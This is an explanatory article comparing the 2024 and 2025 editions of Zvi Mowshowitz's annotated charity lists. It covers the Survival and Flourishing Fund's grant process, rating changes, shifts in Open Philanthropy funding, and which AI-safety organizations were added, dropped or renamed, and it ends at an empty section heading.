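# Zvi Mowshowitz's Big Nonprofits Posts: what changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions

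## The two posts and the 2024 starting point

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He used to play the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally. He also founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that wants to repeal the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels.

In November 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz published *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), a long annotated list of charities he thought worth donating to. He published a second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), in November 2025. Most of the organizations on both lists work on the danger that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The rest deal with pandemics, food supplies after a nuclear war, new cities in Africa and a few more unusual causes. There is no 2026 edition. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* on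 December 1 that he had not had time to renew the list, and he offered an update on his top picks instead.

Both lists grew out of Mowshowitz's work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. SFF invites outsiders, called recommenders, to decide which applicants get the money. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set SFF up largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't make the decisions, and could stop worrying that everyone he talked to was fundraising. Mowshowitz was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025. After the first round, he wrote mainly to explain the process and encourage more applications. After the second, he described the process in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), then published the 2024 list because he now knew of more good applicants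 than SFF could fund and many donors did not know where to give.

### How SFF divided the money in 2024

Applications went first to the speculation granters, who have a budget for funding applicants without waiting for the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made this step compulsory for the first time in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024). Applicants that got at least $10,000 from the speculation granters went through to the main round, and recommenders could choose whether to consider the rest. SFF refilled the speculation granters' budgets according to how highly the recommenders later rated their picks, which gave them a reason to choose well.

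Twelve recommenders then took over, six in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. The fairness track looked for work on monopoly, discrimination and who shares in the benefits of AI, while the freedom track looked for work on free speech, privacy and self-government. All three tracks considered the same applications. Mowshowitz was in the freedom track and found it isolating, because he could compare notes with only two other people. He found few applications with a strong freedom argument. He moved those up his ranking and otherwise backed whatever he thought was best.

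The recommenders had three or four meetings of three hours each, plus whatever time they spent reading in between. They gave each applicant a value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the applicant already had. In 2021 a recommender could set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money stopped being useful, and how sharply the curve bent between the two. That made it hard to say that a group urgently needed $100,000 and should get nothing more. A group that asked for $500,000 almost automatically improved its chances of getting the first $100,000. In 2024 recommenders could build the curve from straight lines, which let them express that judgment. This was useful to Mowshowitz, who had pointed out in 2021 that the process rewarded large requests and who in 2024 read many applications from groups asking for far more than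 they had ever spent.

Tallinn and the other funders decided how much each recommender would direct, and a program then allocated the money in turns of $1,000. On each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 went to the applicant that ranked highest on that recommender's curves, given what every applicant had received so far. For example, if a recommender wanted a group called Acme to have $100,000 before anyone else got anything, all of that recommender's turns went to Acme until its total, including money from others, reached $100,000. The recommender's turns then moved on to the next applicant. This continued until every recommender's budget was spent. An applicant that already had a speculation grant received only the amount by which its new total exceeded that grant.

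Under these rules, an applicant needs a strong supporter among the recommenders more than it needs general approval. The results in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) are consistent with this. The Topos Institute, which does mathematics meant to help make AI safe, got $213,000, all from the freedom track. General approval also counted, because SFF added a simulated thirteenth recommender whose curves were the average of the other twelve. This recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in the round.

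The freedom track directed $3.29 million. An even split would give each of its three members about $1.1 million, which matches Mowshowitz's estimate that about $1 million depended on his decisions. He had well over 100 applications to judge, more than twice as many as in 2021, and no more time than he had then. Spending half an hour on each would have taken more than fifty hours.

This is why he calls the job "blitz chess", after games in which players have only a few minutes for all their moves. He read most applications once, looked at some of the linked documents, decided they were unlikely to meet his bar, and ranked them as best he could. Even those he took most seriously mostly got thirty to sixty minutes on the phone. He felt surest when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as a person he trusted vouching for the project or excellent work he could check himself. He admits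 that this favors insiders and that he did not know what to do about it. The same bias must affect the lists, since many of their ratings rest on the same hurried reading.

### Reading an entry

Each entry gives a focus, a leader, a level of funding needed, a confidence level and a comment. In the 2024 edition, for example, Transluce's focus is interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI model) and tools for controlling AI, and its leaders are Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann. Its funding needed is High, which means it could probably make good use of more than about $2 million. Medium means between about $250,000 and $2 million, and Low means less than about $250,000.

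Mowshowitz gave Transluce a confidence level of Low, which is still praise, because most SFF applicants did not make the list. He uses High when he knows enough to be confident that an organization is "at least a good pick", and Medium or Low when he is less sure and wants donors to do more of their own checking. He had confirmed that the Transluce team was credible, but the organization was new and planned to spend far more than SFF could have provided, and he had not done the investigation that a bet of that size requires.

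The two scales measure separate things. METR, which tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, had a High confidence rating but needed no money because it had just raised a lot. Mowshowitz wrote the ratings for outside donors, whose situation is different, and they don't record how he voted inside SFF. For instance, he decided early in the 2024 round not to fund any regranters, organizations that take donations and pass them on as grants, because he could fund good projects directly. He still lists six for people who want to save time.

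Mowshowitz includes the leader's name so that readers can check that they have the right organization in mind, but he warns that it is sometimes just the person who handled the fundraising. A new name in 2025 therefore suggests that the leadership changed but doesn't prove it.

Omissions are much harder to interpret than entries. Mowshowitz prints only positive assessments, so he leaves out organizations he has nothing helpful to say about. He also leaves out those that would rather not appear, several of which asked him to drop entries he had already written. Others are missing because he ran out of time or had never heard of them. He asks readers not to take an absence as criticism, but concedes that it is still some evidence, adding that he knows "how Bayesian evidence works".

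Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes, got $353,000 from the freedom track in 2024, more than any other applicant, but it is not in the 2024 edition. Its supporters may have been the other two members of the track, or it may have asked to be left out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its figures by track and not by person, so outsiders can't tell why it is missing.

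### The 2024 edition

The 2024 edition now has 74 entries in nine categories. It may have had a different number when it was published, because Mowshowitz promised to remove anyone who objected, and he has edited the page since. The entry for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a note correcting its name.

| Category | Entries | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own projects | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
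| Non-technical AI research and education | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AI policy and diplomacy | 15 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Machine-learning alignment research | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Math, decision theory and agent foundations | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Other projects, including technology | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological risks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Regranters | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Talent funnels | 15 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 74 | 33 | 20 | 21 |

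Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people want. Agent foundations is mathematical research on how idealized agents reason and decide, which its supporters see as a route to safe AI. Talent funnels are programs that recruit, train or place people instead of doing the work directly.

Policy groups and talent funnels have fifteen entries each, but only one policy group is rated Low, compared with eight talent funnels. Mowshowitz had decided to give talent programs low priority in the 2024 round, and some of those Lows probably reflect how little time he spent on them.

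Mowshowitz had struggled to find applicants worth funding in 2021, but in 2024 he had "an embarrassment of riches". There were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. Part of the improvement came from SFF's speculation grants, which did not exist as a filter in 2021. Mowshowitz says they greatly raised the average quality of the applications that reached him.

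The filter does not account for everything, because the recommenders did not have enough money for everything they wanted to fund. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how the recommenders would have allocated another $5 million. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that already had more than $1.1 million from the round, would have received another $320,000. Palisade Research, which builds demonstrations of what AI systems can do, would have received $250,000 on top of its $586,000.

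### What changed in the method in 2025

Mowshowitz's 2025 edition combines what he learned in the 2024 and 2025 rounds and adds some organizations that applied to neither. The post was already very long, so he set a higher bar for inclusion, especially for newcomers. He also says he silently leaves out an organization if he thinks it is a poor use of extra money even within its own field, or if sharing his full opinion would do it more harm than good. An organization that dropped off the list between editions may not have done anything wrong, because he also gives innocent reasons for removal, such as a fear that his knowledge had gone out of date.

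If Mowshowitz had last investigated an organization in 2024 and had heard nothing since, he lowered his confidence level somewhat in the 2025 edition, only because his information was old. A drop from Medium to Low therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything about the organization changed.

Mowshowitz reused much of his 2024 wording, so a comment in the 2025 edition is not always a fresh judgment. In 2024 he wrote that the Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and internet outages, was designing an emergency satellite system whose first satellite "goes up in June". The 2025 edition has the same phrase. He probably carried the sentence over, though the launch may have slipped by a year.

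Mowshowitz kept the same dollar thresholds for the "funding needed" ratings, so readers can compare those ratings directly across the two years. The 2025 list also has a website version that readers can search or sort by mission, funding needed or confidence.

### Conflicts of interest

Mowshowitz discloses in the entries his ties to several of the organizations he recommends. Both editions open with his own projects, Balsa Research and the blog. He is on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and used to be the umbrella organization for Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum that carries his writing, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley where he has attended many events. He has known the people involved for a long time. The Good Ancestor Foundation helps arrange funding for his work. He also hands out grants through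 Manifund, another organization on the list.

Both editions give Balsa, the blog, Lightcone and the Good Ancestor Foundation a confidence rating of High. CFAR has an entry only in 2025, also rated High. Manifund is rated Medium in both years.

Balsa has also had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $33,000 for it in 2024 under the name Balsa Policy Institute. All of that came from the freedom track, and the published figures do not show which of the three recommenders directed it. The declared ties affect five of the 74 entries in the 2024 edition, too few to change any count much, but a donor about to follow one of those five recommendations has more reason to get a second opinion.

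## How funding changed between the editions

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 Open Philanthropy stopped supporting Lightcone, which is on both of Mowshowitz's lists, but increased its overall funding for AI safety.

### What Open Philanthropy stopped funding

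In June 2024, five months before the first list, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas and did not plan to enter new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one program. Good Ventures said that it had expanded quickly and that each new area had taken more of its leaders' time and energy than planned. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It expected to miss some good opportunities and hoped other donors would fund them.

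Good Ventures did not name the areas, but commenters on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Open Philanthropy's forum post relaying the news, listed the ones they knew of: wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). In another thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the research group Rethink Priorities said that much of its recent work had depended on the money for invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, promised to sustain its insect work through 2026.

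The rationality community, a loose network centered on LessWrong of people who try to reason more clearly and who worried about AI early, is one of the few of these areas that have much to do with Mowshowitz's lists. Moskovitz explained in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* why he no longer wanted to support it. Every grant he lacked conviction about caused him stress and used up attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He also felt responsible for what grantees did. At first he tried to pick out the individual grants that would cause trouble, but he couldn't predict them well enough, and he had disagreed with the results too often to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgment. He therefore excluded broad areas, knowing that he would lose some valuable work. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed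 to do good on balance.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that this was closer to a blacklist than a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone works on AI risk, a cause Good Ventures still funds, and he wanted funders to judge Lightcone by its effect on that risk. He also argued that the odd ideas Good Ventures was abandoning had attracted other donors, including Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz doubted this and thought a different approach could have attracted many more donors.

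In the 2024 edition, Mowshowitz writes that OpenPhil would not fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders found Lightcone highly effective. The exchange explains how this could happen, since the staff who assessed Lightcone did not control the money.

By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider more right-of-center AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. It did not mention the rationality community. On November 18, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it wanted to advise many donors and chose the name because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), had written that about 15% of the money in 2024 came from donors other than Good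 Ventures. Funding from those other donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million.

Coefficient Giving also directed more money overall, over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million because better AI models had made safety experiments more practical and the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. Most of the field had a better chance of getting money in 2025 than in 2024, though groups that Good Ventures had ruled out did not benefit.

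### What Mowshowitz says about it

Mowshowitz says very little about these changes. In his article on the 2024 round, he gives "other major funders stepping back from entire areas" as a reason he could not completely ignore what other funders were doing, but he does not name the funders that stepped back. If he meant Good Ventures, "entire areas" is accurate from the point of view of the groups in those areas, though the cuts were a small share of its giving.

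In the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz drops the remark about Lightcone and gives no sign that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind. He mentions OpenPhil only in the entry for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with good connections among Republicans. He writes there that IAPS's funding should ideally be "fully distinct from OpenPhil". The only reason he gives is its "goals and approach". He may have thought the association would hurt IAPS with Republicans, since Moskovitz had mentioned anxiety about retribution for his political work.

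Open Philanthropy still supported at least one organization Mowshowitz recommends, Palisade Research. It recommended $1,680,000 for Palisade in the month of the announcement, according to Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support*, and another $1,843,463 in May 2025, according to *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. Each grant was about three times what Palisade got from SFF's 2024 round. Even so, Mowshowitz raised Palisade's "funding needed" rating from Medium to High, and in December 2025 Palisade Research (2025) told donors that it had about seven months of operating money left.

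### Lightcone

A lawsuit from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, also made it very difficult for Lightcone to raise money in 2024 until the two sides settled. The settlement was expensive, and Lightcone had to look elsewhere to rebuild its reserves because Open Philanthropy had refused to fund it. Part of that refusal came before the June announcement. By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it would not fund any Lightcone project except LessWrong.

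Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend about $3 million over the next twelve months, according to Habryka's fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). Its savings would have lasted less than a month. It had bought the Lighthaven site for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million more on renovations. Habryka wrote that most of Lightcone's past funders could no longer support it, or expected to give less, for reasons that had little to do with how effective it was.

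In the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz still puts the cost at about $3 million a year, some of which Lighthaven earns back by renting out its space. He no longer mentions the lawsuit or empty reserves. Lightcone is now his top pick, and he thinks it could use more than ten times that annual cost, first to pay off its mortgage and buy neighboring buildings, and later perhaps to open more sites. He rates its funding need as High in both editions, but in 2024 it needed money to keep going, while in 2025 he mostly describes ways it could grow.

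### METR

METR's rating changed more than any other. It needed no funding in 2024 because it had just found major funding from outside the usual circle of donors, as Mowshowitz had hoped. During the SFF round, he decided to save his money for groups that would struggle to find another funder, since METR's budget was growing larger than SFF's and any donor could easily understand its work.

A year later METR was raising money again, and Mowshowitz rated its need for funding High. He thinks AI companies should pay for all of METR's work, but they don't. He recommends METR to donors with a lot of money who want a choice they can easily justify to others. Nothing in either entry suggests that a funder had dropped METR. Its annual budget is large enough that even a very large gift eventually runs out.

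### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's funding need went from "Medium" in 2024 to "None Right Now" in 2025. In 2024, Mowshowitz found its application the most convincing of those where he had no conflict of interest. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and given up what looked like most of his wealth to keep the right to criticize the company. Mowshowitz thought donors should reward him for that, whatever he did next.

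In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, which Mowshowitz says the US vice president read and took seriously. Private donors and SFF then gave the group enough money to be comfortable for the medium term. It now needs donations less, but Mowshowitz still considers it an excellent choice and still argues for rewarding Kokotajlo.

### The Center for AI Policy

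The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards. In 2024, Mowshowitz rated his confidence in it as High and its funding needs as Medium, and described it as small and just starting out. He especially liked a bill it had drafted. He thought the bill's thresholds for computing power were too low, but wanted Congress to have a careful text ready in case a disaster made it legislate in a hurry.

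The center has no entry in 2025, and Mowshowitz does not say why. He drops organizations for many reasons, so the two lists do not show what became of the center or whether it lost its funding. Its High rating in 2024 makes it unlikely that the higher bar for inclusion was the only reason for its omission.

### How the funding ratings changed

Across the whole list, the number of entries with High funding needed doubled.

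| Funding needed | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| High (above about $2 million) | 16 | 32 |
| Medium (about $250,000 to $2 million) | 44 | 31 |
| Low (below about $250,000) | 11 | 16 |
| None | 3 | 3 |
| No rating | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 83 |

The longer list accounts for only a small part of the increase in High entries, because their share of the list also rose, from 22% to 39%. Twelve of the original sixteen High organizations kept that rating, twelve others rose to it, and eight were new to the list. The entry without a rating is a second entry for the Effective Institutions Project, which Mowshowitz lists once for its own work and once as an adviser to donors.

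Of the 68 entries in both editions, 14 rose, 6 fell and 48 stayed the same. Besides METR and Palisade, those that rose include Timaeus, which does interpretability research, the Topos Institute, and the Tarbell Center, which trains journalists to cover AI. Mowshowitz's own Balsa Research went from Low to Medium.

Ratings of funding need fell for six organizations. IAPS, the Alignment Research Center and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, went from High to Medium. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, went from Medium to Low. The AI Futures Project and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from Medium to none. Longview was raising money for its conferences in 2024 but was not seeking any in 2025.

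These ratings measure how much money an organization could use well, not how badly it needs the money. Mowshowitz gives a High only if he is confident that the organization can grow with more funding. He writes that many more organizations now qualify because they plan to spend far more than before and nearly all of them want to double their staff. In his introduction to alignment research, he also writes that more funding was available than a year earlier, which agrees with Coefficient Giving's figures. More ambitious plans therefore explain the increase in High ratings better than a shortage of donors does.

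Some changes have even simpler explanations. Convergence Analysis, which writes reports on how AI might develop, rose from Medium to High. The 2024 rating covered only its work on scenarios, the part Mowshowitz liked best, while the 2025 rating covers everything it does. Apollo Research fell to Medium, yet its entry still has the 2024 sentence about needing "serious funding".

A well-funded organization can also have a High rating. FAR.AI, an alignment research group, is rated High in both editions, and in 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that it was still short of money. In January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving and SFF among its main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

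A reader of the 2025 edition objected to the rating for the opposite reason. A group with a budget under $250,000 is rated Low even if it will close next month without donations, so donors who skim the list may conclude that it doesn't need their money. This criticism of the label is fair, and "Room for funding" would be closer to what Mowshowitz means.

Mowshowitz would still resist ranking groups by how close they are to closing. In 2025 he added a warning against donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" and give only when an important project is in danger. He argues that they reward organizations for putting their best work at risk and punish those that plan carefully. That is a good reason not to base every donation on urgency, but donors could still benefit from knowing how long each group can keep operating. In 2024, they would have learned much more about Lightcone from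 a separate note on how many months of money each organization had left than from the word "High".

### Money from AI company employees

In 2025 Mowshowitz also expected the supply of money to grow soon, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to sell their shares and give away much of the proceeds, partly through donor-advised funds. These accounts give donors a tax deduction when they pay in and let them choose the charities later. He saw the prospect of more money as an argument against giving talent programs low priority, as he had done, since the field would need more people to use it.

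He encourages these employees to compare notes with people they know and trust, so they don't all repeat the same research. He worries that they will leave too many decisions to large institutions, including those of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money), or give directly to big foundations, where the money "will often get captured". He also warns that fundraisers target people known to have money to give, which can spoil friendships and make it harder to get honest information. He thinks these employees are especially good judges of technical alignment research, because they understand the work and know the people doing it. They can also help researchers get access to AI companies.

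By 2026, funders expected to give much more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated table of grantmakers, lists what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving's figure rises from $400 million to $1 billion, and Longview's from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, expects to give $250 million, though this money comes from the company's nonprofit, not its employees. In its March letter, however, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because it also wanted to spend time building new organizations.

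Some funders were already spending more because they expected other donors to give more later. Coefficient Giving had promised $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to improve health in poor countries. In July, GiveWell announced in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had raised the amount to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving described this as a one-off increase, made because it expected donors to give much more to such work in the future.

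None of these figures separates gifts by AI company employees from other donations. They show that large funders shared Mowshowitz's expectation, but not how much the employees had already given or whether they followed his advice to decide for themselves.

### SFF's own growth

SFF also gave more in 2025. It recommended $19.01 million in its 2024 round and, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, gave $35 million in 89 grants in 2025. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of grants, but the increase is large enough that it is probably real. The bulletin forecasts $30 million for 2026.

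In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also began to offer matching pledges. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that a funder of the round promises to match outside donations to an organization. Palisade, for example, could have every donation doubled up to a total of $1,133,000. The new rules made the recommenders' job harder. Mowshowitz adjusted his ratings to allow for matching and, as a result, gave the Effective Institutions Project less than he later wished he had.

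In both editions, Mowshowitz says he would choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) if he had to give a large sum to one regranter. In 2024 he suggests giving it money, but in 2025 he explains that SFF does not accept donations and instead looks for partners to fund part of a round, with a minimum of $250,000. The applicants and recommenders are already doing the work, so a new funder could support many good projects without building its own process. He thinks larger sums would also motivate recommenders to spend more time on their decisions, which he complains are hurried.

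SFF particularly wants American partners who can support politically active groups. Ordinary US charities (501(c)(3)s) can spend only a limited amount on political work, so some advocates set up a separate 501(c)(4), which can lobby more freely. The Center for AI Safety has one, and Mowshowitz advises donors who don't need a tax deduction to give to it first. SFF has found gaps in the funding of such groups, which a partner with $250,000 could help fill. Mowshowitz does not recommend partnering with SFF to anyone who mainly wants to support individuals or very small projects, because SFF is not good at making small grants.

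## Organizations added, dropped and under new leaders

The list grew from 74 entries to 83. Mowshowitz kept 68 of the 2024 entries, dropped six, and added 14 organizations. The other new entry is a second one for the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to influence important decisions about AI. He has not reviewed its advice to donors, but trusts that advice because of what he has seen of the group's other work.

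### The six that disappeared

Mowshowitz does not explain any of the six removals individually, though his 2024 comments offer a few clues.

Psychosecurity Ethics, a project at EURAIO, had all the money it needed in 2024. It held summits on how to stop AI from manipulating people and eroding their autonomy. Mowshowitz included it because he expected it to need donations later and wanted to offer something to readers who don't worry about human extinction.

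The German Primate Center had proposed creating primates from edited stem cells, a technique that might one day let any couple have a child. Mowshowitz recommended only that proposal, not the whole center, so the entry may have gone out of date.

The 2025 edition leaves out the MSEP project of Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s. In 2024 Drexler was raising money for the project, which aimed to improve understanding of nanotechnology, partly through games. Mowshowitz thought this a clear case of "shut up and take my money", though he worried about Drexler's plan to make the technology open source. In the 2024 entry for Speculative Technologies, which supports similar research, he also wondered whether donors should fund Drexler himself first. He cut that remark in 2025, so he probably left out the project on purpose, but it's unclear whether he had changed his mind or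 Drexler had stopped asking for money.

Arkose helped people get into AI safety with half-hour phone calls, a job board and introductions. Mowshowitz had called it a "highly plausible choice" for donors who wanted to fund that kind of work, but doubted the field needed more of it. The remaining two are the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI.

Three of the six organizations removed had a High confidence level in 2024: Psychosecurity Ethics, Drexler's project and the Center for AI Policy. They were among 33 High entries. The other removals were one of the 20 Medium entries and two of the 21 Low ones. Six removals are too few to establish a pattern, but low ratings don't seem to explain them.

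### PauseAI

PauseAI wants a treaty that would stop the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to control it. Its 2024 entry covered two organizations, one in the United States under Holly Elmore and a global one under Joep Meindertsma. Mowshowitz did not think a pause was close to the best policy at the time. He still liked that people who believed in one were saying so in public, and he recommended PauseAI to donors who agreed with it.

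The November 2025 podcast version of the 2025 edition has a chapter on PauseAI, but a copy of Mowshowitz's text saved in April 2026 has no PauseAI entry, so he must have removed it after publication. The edition originally had at least 84 entries, and only five of the 2024 organizations were certainly missing from it.

Mowshowitz gives no reason in the post for removing PauseAI. PauseAI may have asked him to remove it, or he may have decided he no longer wanted to recommend it.

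Elmore told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that what Mowshowitz does is "the definition of regulatory capture", meaning that the people who should restrain an industry end up serving it. The interview took place around June 2026, after the PauseAI entry had been removed. An earlier quarrel could have led to the removal, but that is only a guess.

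Elmore's manner has also divided the two PauseAI organizations. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 fundraising appeal for the global group, da Rui and Fournes told readers that PauseAI US was a separate body with its own leaders and approach. Dave Kasten, a commenter, wasn't satisfied. He accused Elmore of personal attacks on him, Mowshowitz and others, and said he had asked both organizations several times to object to the attacks. PauseAI US's development director defended her, arguing that people who join AI companies hear mostly praise and ought to hear that the work is wrong.

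PauseAI has since broken with PauseAI US. Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote its explanation that attacking people's character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence. One commenter blames SFF for part of PauseAI's trouble, saying that SFF refused to fund any advocacy or anything that resembled a call for violence, including jokes by fictional characters. Even if this is accurate, it would not explain why Mowshowitz removed the entry, because he lists organizations that never applied to SFF. He also still recommends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now mainly campaigns for an international halt to AI progress.

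Donors who found PauseAI through the 2024 edition now have to choose between two quite different groups. Maxime Fournes is chief executive of the global group. He and da Rui said it had spent under $600,000 since 2023, had a presence in more than 15 countries and would run out of money in October 2026. PauseAI US has three employees. It began with protests outside AI companies, but Elmore told Shapira that it now focuses on helping voters talk to their elected representatives. She has moved to Washington.

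### The fourteen newcomers

| Organization | What it does | Confidence | Funding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Monitors AI companies' safety plans and records | High | Low |
| Secure AI Project | Campaigns for safety and security protocols | High | High |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Teaches reasoning skills | High | High |
| The Bramble Center | Runs workshops on practical courage | High | Low |
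| CivAI | Makes vivid demonstrations of AI risks | Medium | High |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Advises whistleblowers at AI companies | Medium | High |
| AI Analysts at RAND | Develops AI systems to assist policymakers | Medium | High |
| AFFINE Algorithm Design | Does agent foundations research | Medium | Low |
| ALTER Israel | Works on AI safety and biological risks in Israel | Medium | Low |
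| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | Combines conferences, research, policy and standards | Low | High |
| Institute for Law and AI | Studies how US and EU law applies to advanced AI | Low | High |
| Macrostrategy Research Institute | Supports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work | Low | High |
| ILINA Program | Develops talent for AI safety in Africa | Low | Low |
| Non-Trivial | Helps high school students into AI safety and biosecurity | Low | Low |

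Mowshowitz had direct experience of all four newcomers he rated High confidence. He had often used AI Lab Watch's findings and had worked with the Secure AI Project. He is on CFAR's board, and he knows Anna Salamon, who leads both CFAR and its spin-off, the Bramble Center. This fits his definition of High, but it also means newcomers he already knew were much more likely to get that rating.

Mowshowitz can rate an organization High without expecting it to succeed. He writes that he does "not have high confidence" that the Bramble Center will work, but he is sure the gamble is worth taking if Salamon and her colleagues want to spend their time on it. CFAR is also something of an experiment. It had held no workshops for many years, partly because of safety concerns, and was restarting them with a mix of old and new material.

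AI Lab Watch can't take donations for now. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, wasn't sure it was the best use of his time and did not want money for work he might stop doing. He asked interested donors to get in touch instead.

Mowshowitz had barely examined some of the new organizations he listed, despite the higher bar for them. He lists the ILINA Program because someone strongly endorsed its past work. He likes the idea behind Non-Trivial but had not confirmed the details. He had not looked closely at IASEAI and writes that he is "passing the opportunity along".

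Mowshowitz likes the basic idea behind several of the more expensive newcomers but is less sure about funding it on a large scale. He is confident that the Institute for Law and AI deserves some funding but not that it should grow a lot. He thinks donors should certainly support the AI Whistleblower Initiative's advice service, Third Opinion, but worries that the organization could lose focus if it expands. RAND, a large policy research institute, is in a good position to get officials to use its AI analysts. He doesn't think private donors should have to pay for those analysts but suspects they may have to.

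Mowshowitz questions whether CivAI's demonstrations of existing dangers help with the larger ones. He presumes they do, because people who have noticed one danger will ask better questions about others.

None of the fourteen has a Medium funding need. Eight are High and six are Low.

### New names and new purposes

Comparing the two lists by name alone greatly overstates the number of organizations added and dropped, because some were renamed. Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI safety, became Encode AI as it moved from volunteers to professional staff. PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for new alignment researchers, shortened its full name, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, to Principles of Intelligence. The Tarbell Fellowship became the Tarbell Center. Other differences are spelling corrections, such as "Pallisade" to Palisade and "Pour Domain"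 to Pour Demain.

The name ALTER refers to different organizations in the two editions. In 2024 it was Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research project, which MIRI used to fund. That project is now called CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and Mowshowitz describes it in the same words he used in 2024. ALTER Israel, which David Manheim leads, is new to the 2025 edition. The two share an email domain, so they are probably connected.

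Atlas Computing kept its name and its leader, Evan Miyazono, but changed its purpose. In 2024 it worked on "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that seeks firm guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Mowshowitz could not see how the plan would work but was glad someone was trying it. By 2025 Atlas was identifying organizations the field lacked and helping to create them, so Mowshowitz moved it from the alignment research category to talent funnels. He says the new strategy makes sense only if the new organizations can expect to find funding, or if Atlas is very good at choosing which ones to create. Donors can't rely on the 2024 assessment because it was mostly about a technical idea that Atlas no longer pursues.

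A few other organizations partly changed direction. The Existential Risk Observatory used to publicize the dangers of AI and organize conferences, and now studies how governments could carry out a pause. The Simon Institute, which promotes international cooperation on AI, is shifting its focus from the Global South to China. The Centre for Enabling Effective Altruism Learning & Research (CEEALAR) used to be a hotel in England that gave people free time to work on good causes. It is adding a program to help start new projects, which Mowshowitz finds less distinctive than the hotel.

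### The two law organizations

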